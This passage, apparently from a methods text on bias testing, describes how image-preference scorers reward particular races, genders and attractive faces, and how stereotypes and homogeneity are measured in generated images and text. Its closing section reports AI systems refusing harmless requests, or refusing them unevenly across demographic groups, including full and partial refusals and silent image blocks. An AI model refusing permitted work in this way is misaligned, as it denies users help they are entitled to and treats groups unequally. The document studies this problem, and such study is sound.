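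PickScore and ImageReward both convert a pair of scores into the probability that a person prefers the first image. For a prompt $x$ and images $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $s$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)}+e^{s(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)]}} .$$

Training adjusts the scorer so that these probabilities match people's choices. Suppose people who see two equally good pictures of a surgeon choose the man 60% of the time. The formula fits best if the man's picture scores higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The scorer cannot distinguish this preference from a difference in quality.

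The formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for "a Black surgeon" and nothing to the scores for "a White surgeon" wouldn't change its predictions. This training therefore doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, which is another reason to score every group's images against the same caption.

### How a scorer creates or hides a gap

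Even with a shared caption, the scorer may rate one group's pictures higher than their quality justifies. Let $q_i$ be the true quality of image $i$, $c_g$ the amount the scorer adds for group $g$, and $\varepsilon_i$ random error. Two lines then describe the problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_i &= q_i + c_g + \varepsilon_i,\\
\text{measured gap} &= \text{true gap} + \text{scorer gap}.
\end{aligned}$$

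The scorer gap is the difference between the two groups' values of $c_g$. If a generator draws both groups equally well but the scorer gap is −0.3, the test shows a quality gap that doesn't exist. A scorer gap of +0.3 would hide a real quality gap if the second group's pictures were worse by 0.3.

More images make the measured gap more precise, but they don't remove the scorer gap. The noise floor doesn't reveal it either. Two batches from "a photo of a Black surgeon" both show Black surgeons, so the scorer's bias shifts both scores by the same amount and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

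Statistics on large image collections can suggest that a scorer is biased, but they can't measure the bias. Taylor and colleagues found that, among images with English captions, those whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to receive at least 6.5 from the LAION predictor, and those whose captions mentioned men were less likely. The predictor may favour women, or carefully lit portraits on the web may more often show women. To separate these explanations, researchers need images that match in everything except the demographic group shown.

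### Scores for matched images of different groups

*Bias at the End of the Score* reports the largest test of this kind. The researchers used three collections of matched images: the artificial faces in CausalFace, Howard and colleagues' SocialCounterfactuals, and PAIRS, which shows people in various professions and settings. They scored the images against captions such as "A photo of a friendly person", using adjectives about warmth, competence, power and beliefs. For pictures of people at work, they used captions that named the job shown.

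For each scorer, collection and caption, they standardised the scores and fitted a regression,

$$s_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race}_i + \beta_2\,\text{gender}_i + \beta_3\,(\text{race}_i\times\text{gender}_i) + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $\beta_2$ is the difference between women and men, measured in standard deviations, and $\beta_3$ is how much that difference varies by race. If the images match and the scorer measures only quality, all three coefficients should be close to zero.

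On average, 27.4 of the 30 captions with the largest gender differences in score were about occupations. Scorers tended to rate women higher for jobs that US labour statistics show are done mostly by women, and men higher for jobs done mostly by men. Men also scored higher for many majority-female occupations, but there was no comparable pattern of women scoring higher for majority-male ones. With so many captions, some differences would be statistically significant by chance, but chance wouldn't make them follow employment figures.

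The scorer gap therefore depends on the caption, so a correction measured with "a photo of a nurse" may have the wrong sign for "a photo of a surgeon". The gap also depends on the picture. Occupation had a weaker effect in SocialCounterfactuals, where uniforms and backgrounds also indicate the job, than with CausalFace's plain faces.

For race, the researchers ranked the images within each matched set and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for captions with negative words such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which asks a model whether a picture shows what the caption describes, ranked White people highest for positive captions but significantly lower for negative ones. A scorer that links White people with good qualities should produce the VQAScore pattern, while the HPS and ImageReward pattern looks more like a general bonus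 for White faces. Average ranks show how consistent an ordering is, but not how large the score differences are.

The researchers acknowledge that these images are not strict counterfactuals, since the people in a set may also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. The SocialCounterfactuals pictures are also AI-generated, so the images of some groups could actually be lower in quality. But a fixed difference in image quality wouldn't explain why the gender gap changes with the occupation in the caption.

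### Optimising images for a higher score

The same researchers also tested whether these score differences are large enough to change what a generator draws. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts its starting noise step by step to raise the score. Each prompt named one of 15 occupations but no demographic group.

The researchers needed starting images of every group, which neutral prompts rarely produce, so they searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, a Black woman when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. They optimised each image for 100 steps. To label race and gender before and after optimisation, they compared each image's CLIP embedding with the average embeddings for people in the Chicago Face Database, who had reported their own race and gender.

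Across three generators, optimisation with ImageReward changed the label to White for 76.1% of images initially labelled non-White, compared with 89.2% for HPS and 36.2% for CLIP. The vast majority of images initially labelled White kept that label. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed the label to male for more than 39% of the images of women.

One alternative explanation is that the starting noise was unusual, so any change to it would return the generator to its default, a White person. The researchers also ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score. Non-White images then mostly kept their labels, and lowering HPS or ImageReward turned more of the other images Black. A return to the default would probably have made people White in both directions.

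The exact percentages are less certain. HPS is a modified version of CLIP, and another version of CLIP assigned the racial labels, so the optimisation may have changed the labels more than the visible faces. The default settings also weight HPS by 5.0 and CLIP by 0.01, probably because their scores are on different scales, so comparing 89.2% with 36.2% doesn't show which scorer is more biased.

Naming the group in the prompt might prevent much of this racial change, but it doesn't prevent every distortion. In a separate experiment, prompts specified gender and often race, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Optimising for PickScore led an automatic filter to flag a larger share of images as sexual or otherwise unsafe, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A swap test that used PickScore as its quality measure could therefore count an increase in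 sexualised pictures of women as an improvement.

### Changing only the lightness of the skin

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) avoids differences between matched images by comparing versions of the same image. Xu made seven versions of each image, one unedited and the others with lighter or darker skin, and left the other pixels almost unchanged. The originals were 210 real photographs and 54 faces generated by SDXL. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward need a caption, so Xu used "a photo" for all three.

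The measure is the change from the original. If $s_i(d)$ is the score of image $i$ after a lightness shift $d$,

$$\Delta_i(d) = s_i(d) - s_i(0) .$$

Xu's asymmetry measure is negative if the scorer favours darkening skin over lightening it. Xu also simulated choosing the highest-scoring of four images and measured how much its skin tone differed from that of a randomly chosen image, in degrees on a scale used by dermatologists. Negative values again mean darker skin. Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

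| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, real | Best-of-four shift, synthetic | Best-of-four shift, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | −0.211* | +0.032* | −26.1°* | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2°* | −3.2°* |
| HPS v2 | −0.0027* | +0.0022* | −14.3°* | +4.3°* |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

On synthetic faces, the LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin. On real faces, both lightening and darkening the skin lowered the score, and this general penalty for editing was much larger than the predictor's slight preference for lighter skin. To test whether the penalty was specific to skin, Xu applied the same lightness shift to everything except the skin. This placebo edit produced a penalty 0.81 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19). The predictor seems to penalise changes to the original photo wherever they occur.

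Xu treats the synthetic result as an artefact of how SDXL renders people, which is a good reason not to conclude that the LAION predictor favours darker-skinned people in general. But the artefact still matters for swap tests, because they score generated images. If darkening an SDXL face raises its score, a tester who uses the LAION predictor on SDXL images has a scorer gap, regardless of how the predictor scores photographs. The cause is also unclear, because each edit keeps the composition fixed in both kinds of image. The 54 synthetic faces came from one generator and only three scenes, so the size of the effect could be quite different with other generators or scenes.

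Xu says these results neither confirm nor refute the finding that HPS and ImageReward rank White people highest, though they may appear to contradict it. A change in lightness doesn't turn a picture of a White person into one of a Black person, because hair texture and facial features stay the same. *Bias at the End of the Score* had rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race partly for this reason, and also because lighting and shading affect it so much.

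The subtraction is another reason, because if a scorer adds $c_g$ to the score of every picture of group $g$, that amount appears in both $s_i(d)$ and $s_i(0)$ and cancels. A scorer could add a large bonus to the score of every picture of a White person and still show no asymmetry in Xu's test. The caption "a photo" also mentions no occupation, and captions that did produced the largest differences between matched images.

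Xu checked whether the scorers' responses to editing varied among seven population groups in the real photographs. After correction, only HPS showed differences. With about 30 photographs per group, the test could easily have missed moderate differences for the other scorers.

### Attractive faces

Part of the gap in a scorer's ratings between groups may come from a preference for attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) told 47 people that they would be ranking AI-generated faces, but two of the faces in each set of four were real photographs. The researchers asked some participants to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference", and later had them rate each face's attractiveness.

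The key comparison was between the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when instructed to judge fidelity ($p = 0.0018$). The effect was larger with the aesthetic instruction. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

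To see how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues simulated Elo ratings, which rise when an image wins a comparison and fall when it loses. They compared less attractive real faces with more attractive AI-generated ones, with average attractiveness ratings of 34.1 and 67.9 out of 100. The AI-generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 67%. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. Because the researchers chose these match-ups deliberately, the results show that a leaderboard could be skewed but don't measure how skewed existing ones are.

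Scorers trained on people's preferences show a similar pattern. The researchers used an editing model to strengthen or weaken each of 40 facial attributes in 100 photographs of celebrities. "Attractive" correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference scorers, including PickScore (0.64) and HPS v2.1 (0.68). For ImageReward, whose annotators received instructions that emphasised fidelity, the correlation was only 0.30. Edits can change properties other than the intended one, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two sets of real photographs.

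Ratings of attractiveness can depend on age, gender and race. "Young" had the second-highest correlation with PickScore, at 0.56. An older surgeon could therefore score lower than an equally well-drawn young one, and a tester might mistake this for worse image quality. Optimising 300 face images for HPS v2.1 changed 61 from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Most of the faces that changed age looked younger. The gender shift was the opposite of ImageReward's effect on pictures of people at work, which is further evidence that score gaps between groups depend on the scorer and the prompt.

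A score's bias towards attractive faces can even override the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α originally produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation for HPS v2.1, the average was 0.87, and the HPS score was also higher.

Mannering and colleagues also corrected the scores with a linear adjustment for predicted attractiveness. For one generator, this reduced the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. But the correction relies on another model's attractiveness ratings. It could also remove a real gap in quality, because a badly drawn face will often look less attractive.

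### Ways to calibrate a scorer

A tester can estimate the scorer gap with real photographs of people from each group, matched for lighting, pose, clothing and camera. If the photographs are equally good, any gap in their average scores comes from the scorer, and the tester can subtract it:

$$\text{estimated true gap} = \text{gap in generated images} - \text{gap in real photographs} .$$

Suppose the gap is −0.30 in generated images and −0.20 in photographs, each with a standard error of 0.08. The estimated true gap is −0.10, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.08^2+0.08^2}$, or about 0.11, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to +0.12. The difference looked clear before the correction but is no longer statistically significant.

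The photographs need the same caption as the generated images and similar settings, because both affect the scorer gap. Even careful matching may not be enough. Mannering and colleagues warn that most preference scorers are less reliable on photographs because they were trained only on AI-generated images. The LAION predictor was trained mainly on photographs, but Xu found that skin lightness affected its scores in opposite directions for real and synthetic faces, so a correction based on the real faces would have made the synthetic result worse.

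Placebo edits avoid this problem because a tester can apply them to the generated images themselves. If darkening the background changes the score as much as darkening the skin, the response isn't specific to skin. A tester can also blur every image by the same amount and check whether the score falls equally for each group. With some scorers, the score doesn't fall at all. PickScore, for example, gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals.

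These edits can show what a scorer responds to, but they can't measure a bonus it gives a whole group, because that bonus cancels when the tester compares an edited image with its original. They also work only for attributes a tester can change cleanly. When Xu stretched or narrowed people's bodies, the scores correlated with the amount of distortion but almost not at all with body width.

Comparing several scorers takes little work, and disagreement between them is informative. If one scorer rates women's pictures higher and another rates men's higher, at least one of them has a scorer gap or is measuring a different property. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the scorers have much in common. The LAION predictor, PickScore and HPS all build on CLIP, and the high-quality photographs in HPSv3's training data were selected with an aesthetic predictor. Averaging the scores would keep any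 bias the scorers share.

Human ratings are still necessary, preferably from people who belong to the groups shown. They may notice details that other raters could miss, such as a physically impossible hairstyle or a wrongly wrapped headscarf. Every rater should score images of every group. If Black raters saw only Black surgeons and White raters saw only White surgeons, a difference in how generously the two panels scored would look like a gap in image quality.

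People from the same group can still share a preference for attractive faces. Asking them about specific defects or fidelity instead of overall appeal should reduce that bias, though the 47-person study found that it persisted when participants were asked to judge fidelity. People from the same group can also disagree with one another. ImageReward's trained annotators agreed on only about 65% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, so each image needs several raters.

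## Detecting stereotypes and sameness within a group

A well-drawn picture can still show a stereotype. A generator might put most male surgeons in an operating theatre and most female surgeons at a patient's bedside, and draw both sets equally well. The tester has to record what the pictures show and then decide whether the difference matters.

### From a difference to a stereotype

The tester first extracts attributes from every output, such as objects, clothing, setting and posture in images, or adjectives in text. The tester then compares how often each attribute appears for each group and judges which differences demean a group or narrow the roles it appears in.

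Mannering (2023), in *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection*, used a simple version of the first two steps. The prompts had the form "a man holding an item" and "a woman holding an item", and an object detector identified what the generator drew. Because "item" is vague, the generator chooses the object, and its choices can reveal an association between gender and objects.

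Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, compare the counts with a bias score. If object $o$ appears $C_m$ times in images from $n_m$ masculine prompts and $C_f$ times in images from $n_f$ feminine prompts,

$$BS(o)=\frac{C_m}{C_m+\frac{n_m}{n_f}\,C_f} .$$

A score of 0.5 means no skew, 1 means the object appears only with men, and 0 means it appears only with women. With equal numbers of prompts, 40 stethoscopes for men and 60 for women give a score of 0.4. Counts of 4 and 6 give the same score but could easily be due to chance, so Wu and colleagues usually leave out rare objects. When a detector reports hundreds of kinds of object, some differences will also be statistically significant by chance, so the tester can use one batch of images to find candidates and a fresh batch to test them.

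The last step, judging which differences are harmful, can't be reduced to a formula. Wu and colleagues note that their method flags associations of women with both dresses and kitchens, though the first may be harmless and the second may not be. The tester therefore needs a stated standard, preferably written before seeing the results. For images of surgeons, it might require that every group appear performing surgery equally often, to within 5 percentage points, and that no group appear in poorer surroundings than another. Smith and colleagues found that many studies of image generators name an ideal but don't state how far a system can depart from it and still pass.

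The standard also has to specify whether flattering generalisations count as stereotypes. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper about variety in the output of language models, describes stereotyping as spreading reductive generalisations about a group. By that definition, the "strength" and "resilience" that *Marked Personas* found in descriptions of Black women would count, although both words are compliments.

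One possible standard is the group's own account of itself. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, asked members of a group to answer questions as themselves and outsiders to answer as if they were members. They then had language models answer as members and checked whose answers the models' were closer to. For the question of what it is like to have a given identity in American society, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using four models and six measures of similarity. When the models answered as a person with impaired vision, they were significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 of the 24. Asked about immigration in the same role, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The highest count, 23 of 24, was for a White person, so the standard doesn't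 only flag marginalised groups.

### Measuring associations with T2IAT

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. The inputs are two concepts, such as career and family, and two attributes, such as male and female. For each concept, the tester generates images from a neutral prompt ("a person focusing on career") and from versions that name a man or a woman. CLIP turns each image into a vector. The association of a neutral image $x$ is its average similarity to the men's images $A$ minus its average similarity to the women's images $B$:

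$$\text{Asc}(x)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(x,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(x,b) .$$

The output is the difference between the two concepts' average associations, with an effect size (the difference divided by the pooled standard deviation) and a p-value computed by shuffling the concept labels 1,000 times. A positive effect size means that the first concept is associated with the first attribute. The researchers ran eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

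| Concepts | Attributes | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.49 | < 0.001 |
| Straight, gay | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.53 | 0.118 |
| European American, African American | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.32 | 0.270 |
| Judaism, Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.10 | 0.442 |
| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −1.24 | 0.019 |
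| Careers, family | Male, female | 0.64 | < 0.001 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 0.19 | 0.200 |

The skin tone result goes against the usual stereotype, because images of dark skin were closer to the pleasant ones. However, it isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, which sets the cut-off at 0.00625. The results for flowers, sexual orientation and careers remain significant.

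Wang and colleagues also asked students whether images from the neutral prompts seemed more male or more female. The students chose male for 75% of the science images and 30% of the arts images, a bigger difference than between careers (75%) and family (40%). Yet the automatic test found a clear effect for careers and none for science. With three students and 20 images per concept, these percentages are rough, but they suggest that CLIP's similarity scores miss some of what people see. The researchers also warn that CLIP may add its own biases.

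### Finding the relevant biases with TIBET

T2IAT requires the tester to know which association to look for. In *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023), a language model, GPT-3.5, makes that choice. Given any prompt, such as "a philosopher", it lists the kinds of bias that might matter and writes counterfactual prompts for each, perhaps "a female philosopher" or "a Native American philosopher". The image generator makes 48 images per prompt, and a vision-language model answers questions about each image. The answers become a list of concepts and how often each appears.

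The Concept Association Score compares the neutral prompt's frequencies $w_k$ with the counterfactual's frequencies $w'_k$:

$$\text{CAS}=\frac{\sum_k \min(w_k,w'_k)}{\sum_k \max(w_k,w'_k)} .$$

Suppose the 48 neutral images of a surgeon show 40 men, 8 women and 30 operating theatres. The prompt "a man surgeon" gives 48 men and 30 theatres, while "a woman surgeon" gives 48 women and 12 theatres. The scores are 70/86, or 0.81, for the man and 20/118, or 0.17, for the woman. TIBET measures how uneven the scores are by dividing their mean absolute deviation by its largest possible value. With two counterfactuals, this equals the difference between the scores, which is 0.64 here.

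Most of that 0.64 reflects who appears in the images for the neutral prompt. If the women's images had also shown 30 operating theatres, their score would have been 0.32 and the difference would still have been 0.49. T2IAT has the same limitation because it also compares neutral images with each group's images. To isolate stereotyped surroundings, the tester should compare the man's and woman's images directly and leave gender words out of the count. The deviation also ignores the level of the scores, so a neutral set that is an equally poor match for every counterfactual gets a perfect score of 0.

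The lists of concepts may be more useful than the scores. The philosophers from the neutral prompt were mostly Greek, and they shared only two of their five most common concepts, "man" and "serious", with the Native American philosophers. Compared with pharmacists from the neutral prompt, those in Asia and Africa were more often men and those in Europe were less often men, a pattern that a test of gender alone would miss. Shukla later extended the approach to such interactions between biases.

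Chinchure and colleagues tested the language model's suggestions on 100 prompts. Human raters agreed with 90% of the biases it proposed, but it found only 54% of the biases the raters chose, and 87% of those about social groups. TIBET's bias measure correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings, compared with 0.07 when CLIP replaced the lists of concepts. The researchers also simulated errors in the vision-language model's answers and found that an error rate of 18% changed the bias measure by about 13%. But the simulated errors were independent. If the vision-language model tends to call a woman in scrubs a nurse, its mistakes will all skew the measure in the same direction, and the effect could be much larger.

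### Tracing the difference through the generator

Wu and colleagues compare three prompts that differ only in "person", "woman" or "man". They took most of the sentences from four collections of image captions, used the same seed within each triplet and tested three versions of Stable Diffusion. The outputs are similarities at three stages: the text encoder's vector for the prompt, the generator's compressed image and the finished picture. With version 1.4 and one set of captions, the neutral prompt's similarities were:

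| Stage | To the feminine version | To the masculine version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| Compressed image | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Finished picture (CLIP) | 0.794 | 0.808 |

The differences were small but had the same direction in every model and caption set. They also persisted in a test of one caption with 1,000 seeds. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text encoder. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because the main network could also add a skew. Feeding altered text vectors into the same generator would be a more direct test.

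The study sorted objects by whether the prompt mentioned them and whether the generator's attention maps linked them to a word in it. Its most useful finding for swap tests is that objects named in the prompt mostly appeared at similar rates for women and men, while the rates for unmentioned objects differed significantly in all the caption sets. In one set of results from version 2.0, where 1 means only men, a baseball team scored 0.91, a salad 0.22 and "family" 0.11. Prompts that leave the setting and props open are therefore better for detecting stereotypes, and users who want to avoid stereotypes can name the props.

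These results depend on the detector. In 100 images, it confirmed 227 of the 346 nouns from the prompts. It reported only 8 nouns that people couldn't see, but it missed many that they could, including 10 women. If it misses more objects in one group's pictures than in another's, it will create a false difference between the groups.

All three methods date from 2023, and the generators they tested are now out of date. But naming a group still affects more than the person's appearance. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pictures of emergencies, where a generator has to show who is in danger and who helps. Even when the prompt specified the demographic group, people's behaviour in the pictures varied with it. The differences were especially large for gender and varied considerably between models. Attribute lists that cover only objects and clothes would miss these differences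 in behaviour.

### Everyday activities

The largest study of gender associations starts from the activity instead of the gender and counts who appears. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 prompts that didn't mention gender, covering activities, places, objects and occupations, and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five open models, versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. A vision-language model labelled the apparent gender of the people in the images. The researchers removed images with no identifiable person or with both men and women, which left 2,293,295.

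Women made up about 88% of the people caring for babies, 85% of those doing crafts and 68% of those doing laundry. They made up 8% of the people maintaining cars, 3% of those mowing lawns and 24% of those in prompts about money. Some results don't match human stereotypes. People associate the flute and violin with women, for example, but the models mostly associated musical instruments as a whole with men. The larger models were not noticeably less biased.

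Girrbach and colleagues didn't test prompts that name a gender, and they say a phrase like "a female engineer" might introduce its own stereotypes. Their results can still help a tester choose what to look for. If images from neutral prompts show men near cars and women near babies, the tester can predict that "a woman in a garage" will more often be shown standing beside the car than repairing it, and then test that prediction.

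### When the pictures of one group look too alike

Comparing averages can hide a difference in variety. If every woman surgeon a model generates looks 40, while half the men look 30 and half look 50, the average ages are equal even though only the men vary in age.

A common measure of within-group variety starts with a vector for each output. For $n$ outputs with vectors $v_i$, the mean pairwise similarity is

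$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j) .$$

Suppose three pictures of women have pairwise similarities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and three of men have 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. The averages are 0.85 and 0.60, so the women's pictures are more alike. Subtracting the average from 1 gives a measure of variety, 0.15 for the women and 0.40 for the men. If the pictures' vectors all have length 1, this measure equals the vectors' total variance, the sum of the variances along every dimension.

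The tester should calculate this separately for each prompt, because pooling surgeons and nurses would count the difference between occupations as variety. A hundred images give 4,950 pairs but only a hundred independent samples, so the tester should compute confidence intervals by resampling images, not pairs. The model that produces the vectors may also place some groups' faces too close together. The tester can check for this, as with a quality scorer, using real photographs in which each group's members are equally varied.

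Homogeneity bias is the tendency to portray members of some groups as more alike than members of others. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) lists it alongside character descriptions and story themes as a place to look for hidden bias in generated text. The best-known evidence comes from Messi Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that a language model's texts about socially subordinate groups were more alike than its texts about dominant ones.

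Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected answers from 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, millennials and people with ADHD, and compared their variety with that of answers from four language models prompted to answer as members of the same groups. The models' answers were less varied for nearly every group and model, on nearly every one of four measures, which included mean pairwise distance and total variance. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five answer categories. When the models were prompted to answer as nonbinary people, their answers often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while nonbinary participants described disagreements about who counts as nonbinary or their own use of several sets of pronouns.

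The researchers attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely text, which favours a typical answer over the full range. Making the sampling more random didn't solve the problem. By the time GPT-4 matched people in the variety of its words, it was writing nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning. The models are from 2023, so the size of the shortfall may have changed. A swap test can miss this problem, because a model that reduces every group to the same low level of variety shows no gap between groups. A tester can detect it only by comparing the outputs with real people's answers.

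The main recent evidence on image generators comes from Mucher and colleagues, who found that images classified as Black were more alike. Darker-skinned faces were also more alike for every type of prompt. But the study's homogeneity gap, a group's internal similarity minus its similarity to other groups, mixes how varied a group is with how distinct it is from the others. Suppose two groups both have an internal similarity of 0.5, but their similarities to everyone else are 0.4 and 0.3. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, although the groups are equally varied and differ only in how distinct they are. A swapped set would give every group the same prompts, so the tester could compare the internal similarities directly.

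### Real frequencies and amplification

Some differences in a generator's output may reflect real differences between groups. Most nurses are women, so a generator that usually draws nurses as women may be reflecting the world. But a real difference can only explain a gap of the same size. If 60% of the people in a job are women and the generator draws a woman every time, the extra 40 percentage points come from the system.

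Girrbach and colleagues compared their images with US workforce statistics for 365 occupations, 187 with a majority of men and 178 with a majority of women. They counted an occupation as amplified if the majority gender was even more common in the images. As shares of each kind of occupation, their results are:

| Model | Amplified, mostly male jobs | Amplified, mostly female jobs |
|---|---|---|
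| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

If the models only exaggerated existing majorities, both columns would be close to 100%. If they only drew too many men, the first would be close to 100% and the second close to 0%. The figures suggest a mixture, with the Flux models exaggerating more and the two medium-sized models leaning more towards men in general. The count doesn't measure the size of each change, so a change from 51% to 52% matters as much as one from 51% to 100%. Still, real frequencies can't explain most of the results for mostly male jobs.

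The training data provide another baseline. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar in which about 10% of generated engineers were women, compared with 25% in the training images. Girrbach and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the choice of prompt may produce some of this apparent amplification. One reason could be markedness, the tendency to mention gender mainly when it is unexpected. Suppose 25 of 100 training images of engineers show women, and 15 of those have captions that say "female engineer". Of the 85 images captioned only "engineer", 10 (about 12%) show women. A generator that draws 10% women for "engineer" would then be close to the training images with that wording.

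Wang and colleagues measured amplification inside the system by comparing associations in the text encoder with those in the images. For computer programmers, the value rose from −0.0039 in the text encoder to 0.0186 in the images. This is weak evidence of amplification because text similarities and image similarities aren't on the same scale.

Scarce training examples, another proposed reason why generators draw some groups badly or rarely, can't alone explain the results of *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark that covers eight image generators. The generators tended to show White people for favourable prompts and marginalised groups for unfavourable ones. Scarcity alone would leave minority groups under-represented in every context, whereas stereotyped training images could produce this reversal.

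Amplification is harder to measure for the contents of a picture. Let $g_w$ and $g_m$ be the shares of generated women and men with some attribute, and $r_w$ and $r_m$ the shares among real people. Then

$$\text{amplification}=(g_m-g_w)-(r_m-r_w) .$$

If a model shows 70% of men surgeons and 45% of women surgeons in an operating theatre, the gap is 25 percentage points. If the real figures are 40% and 35%, the real gap is 5 points, so the model amplifies it by 20. But nobody publishes statistics on how often surgeons are photographed in operating theatres. Without such data, Girrbach and colleagues could prove amplification only for occupations. A tester could count attributes in photographs from hospital websites, but if a hospital poses its women surgeons differently from the men, the baseline will include that difference.

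Even a good baseline doesn't settle whether a difference between groups is acceptable. Workforce figures from one country may be wrong for a user in another, and a real difference may result from discrimination. Demeaning content is also hard to justify by how often it matches reality. Even if some Black surgeons work in run-down clinics, that doesn't justify placing one there when the user asked only for a Black surgeon and the same request for a White surgeon doesn't produce that setting.

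## Refusals that fall unevenly across groups

Measures of quality, stereotyping and variety score only the answers a system gives. If the system refuses most requests about one group but answers the rest well, the group can look well served. A swap test therefore has to count refusals as a separate outcome.

### Kinds of refusal and how to detect them

In a full refusal, the system declines the whole task. In a partial refusal, it does some of the task and declines the rest. The system may also add a disclaimer, such as a reminder that it is an AI, and then answer in full. It may give one group a shorter answer than another, with no sign of refusal. An image filter can block output without notice, returning a blank picture or fewer pictures than usual.

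| What the user gets | How to detect it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | Search for stock phrases such as "I can't assist" | Misses refusals that politely change the subject |
| Partial refusal | Ask people or a language model to compare the answer with the request | Raters disagree about where to draw the line |
| Disclaimer, then an answer | Check the opening, then check whether the task is complete | A phrase search may count it as a refusal |
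| Shortened answer | Compare the lengths of completed answers | A shorter answer can be just as useful |
| Silent block | Count the images and look for blank or blurred ones | A technical fault can look the same |

Full refusals are the easiest to detect. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) first searched for each model's stock refusal phrases, which identified about 72% of responses as full refusals. Each model then classified the rest of its own responses. The researchers checked the results against human labels for 500 responses. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 98% for full refusals but only about 55% for partial refusals and for compliance. The two annotators agreed on 49% of partial refusals. Part of the difficulty is that the study counted a complete answer with a disclaimer as a partial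 refusal.

Detection errors are most misleading when they differ between groups. Li, Chen and Saphra's *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) labelled GPT-3.5's responses with both a phrase search and GPT-4o. Users who introduced themselves as teenagers received the fewest stock refusals, because GPT-3.5 more often steered them to another subject. A phrase search alone would suggest that GPT-3.5 was most willing to help teenagers. But by GPT-4o's labels, users aged 55 to 64 received the fewest refusals when they asked for restricted information.

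Image products have more ways to refuse. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) found six types of refusal across five commercial generators. A product might reject the prompt, withhold the finished images, show a black screen, ask for a more specific prompt, return fewer than four images or blur them. The last four occurred only with DALL·E 3 in Microsoft's Image Creator. A script that saves every file it receives could count a black screen as a picture and fail to record that one of four images is missing.

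### Refusals of harmless requests

In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues asked Meta's Llama models to complete harmless sentences such as "[NAME] got into the plane to". The sentences touched on stereotypes from a dataset Meta had used to check Llama 2's safety. They used names instead of explicit identity terms because Llama 2 was known to react strongly to those terms. They ran 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models and labelled all 21,504 responses by hand.

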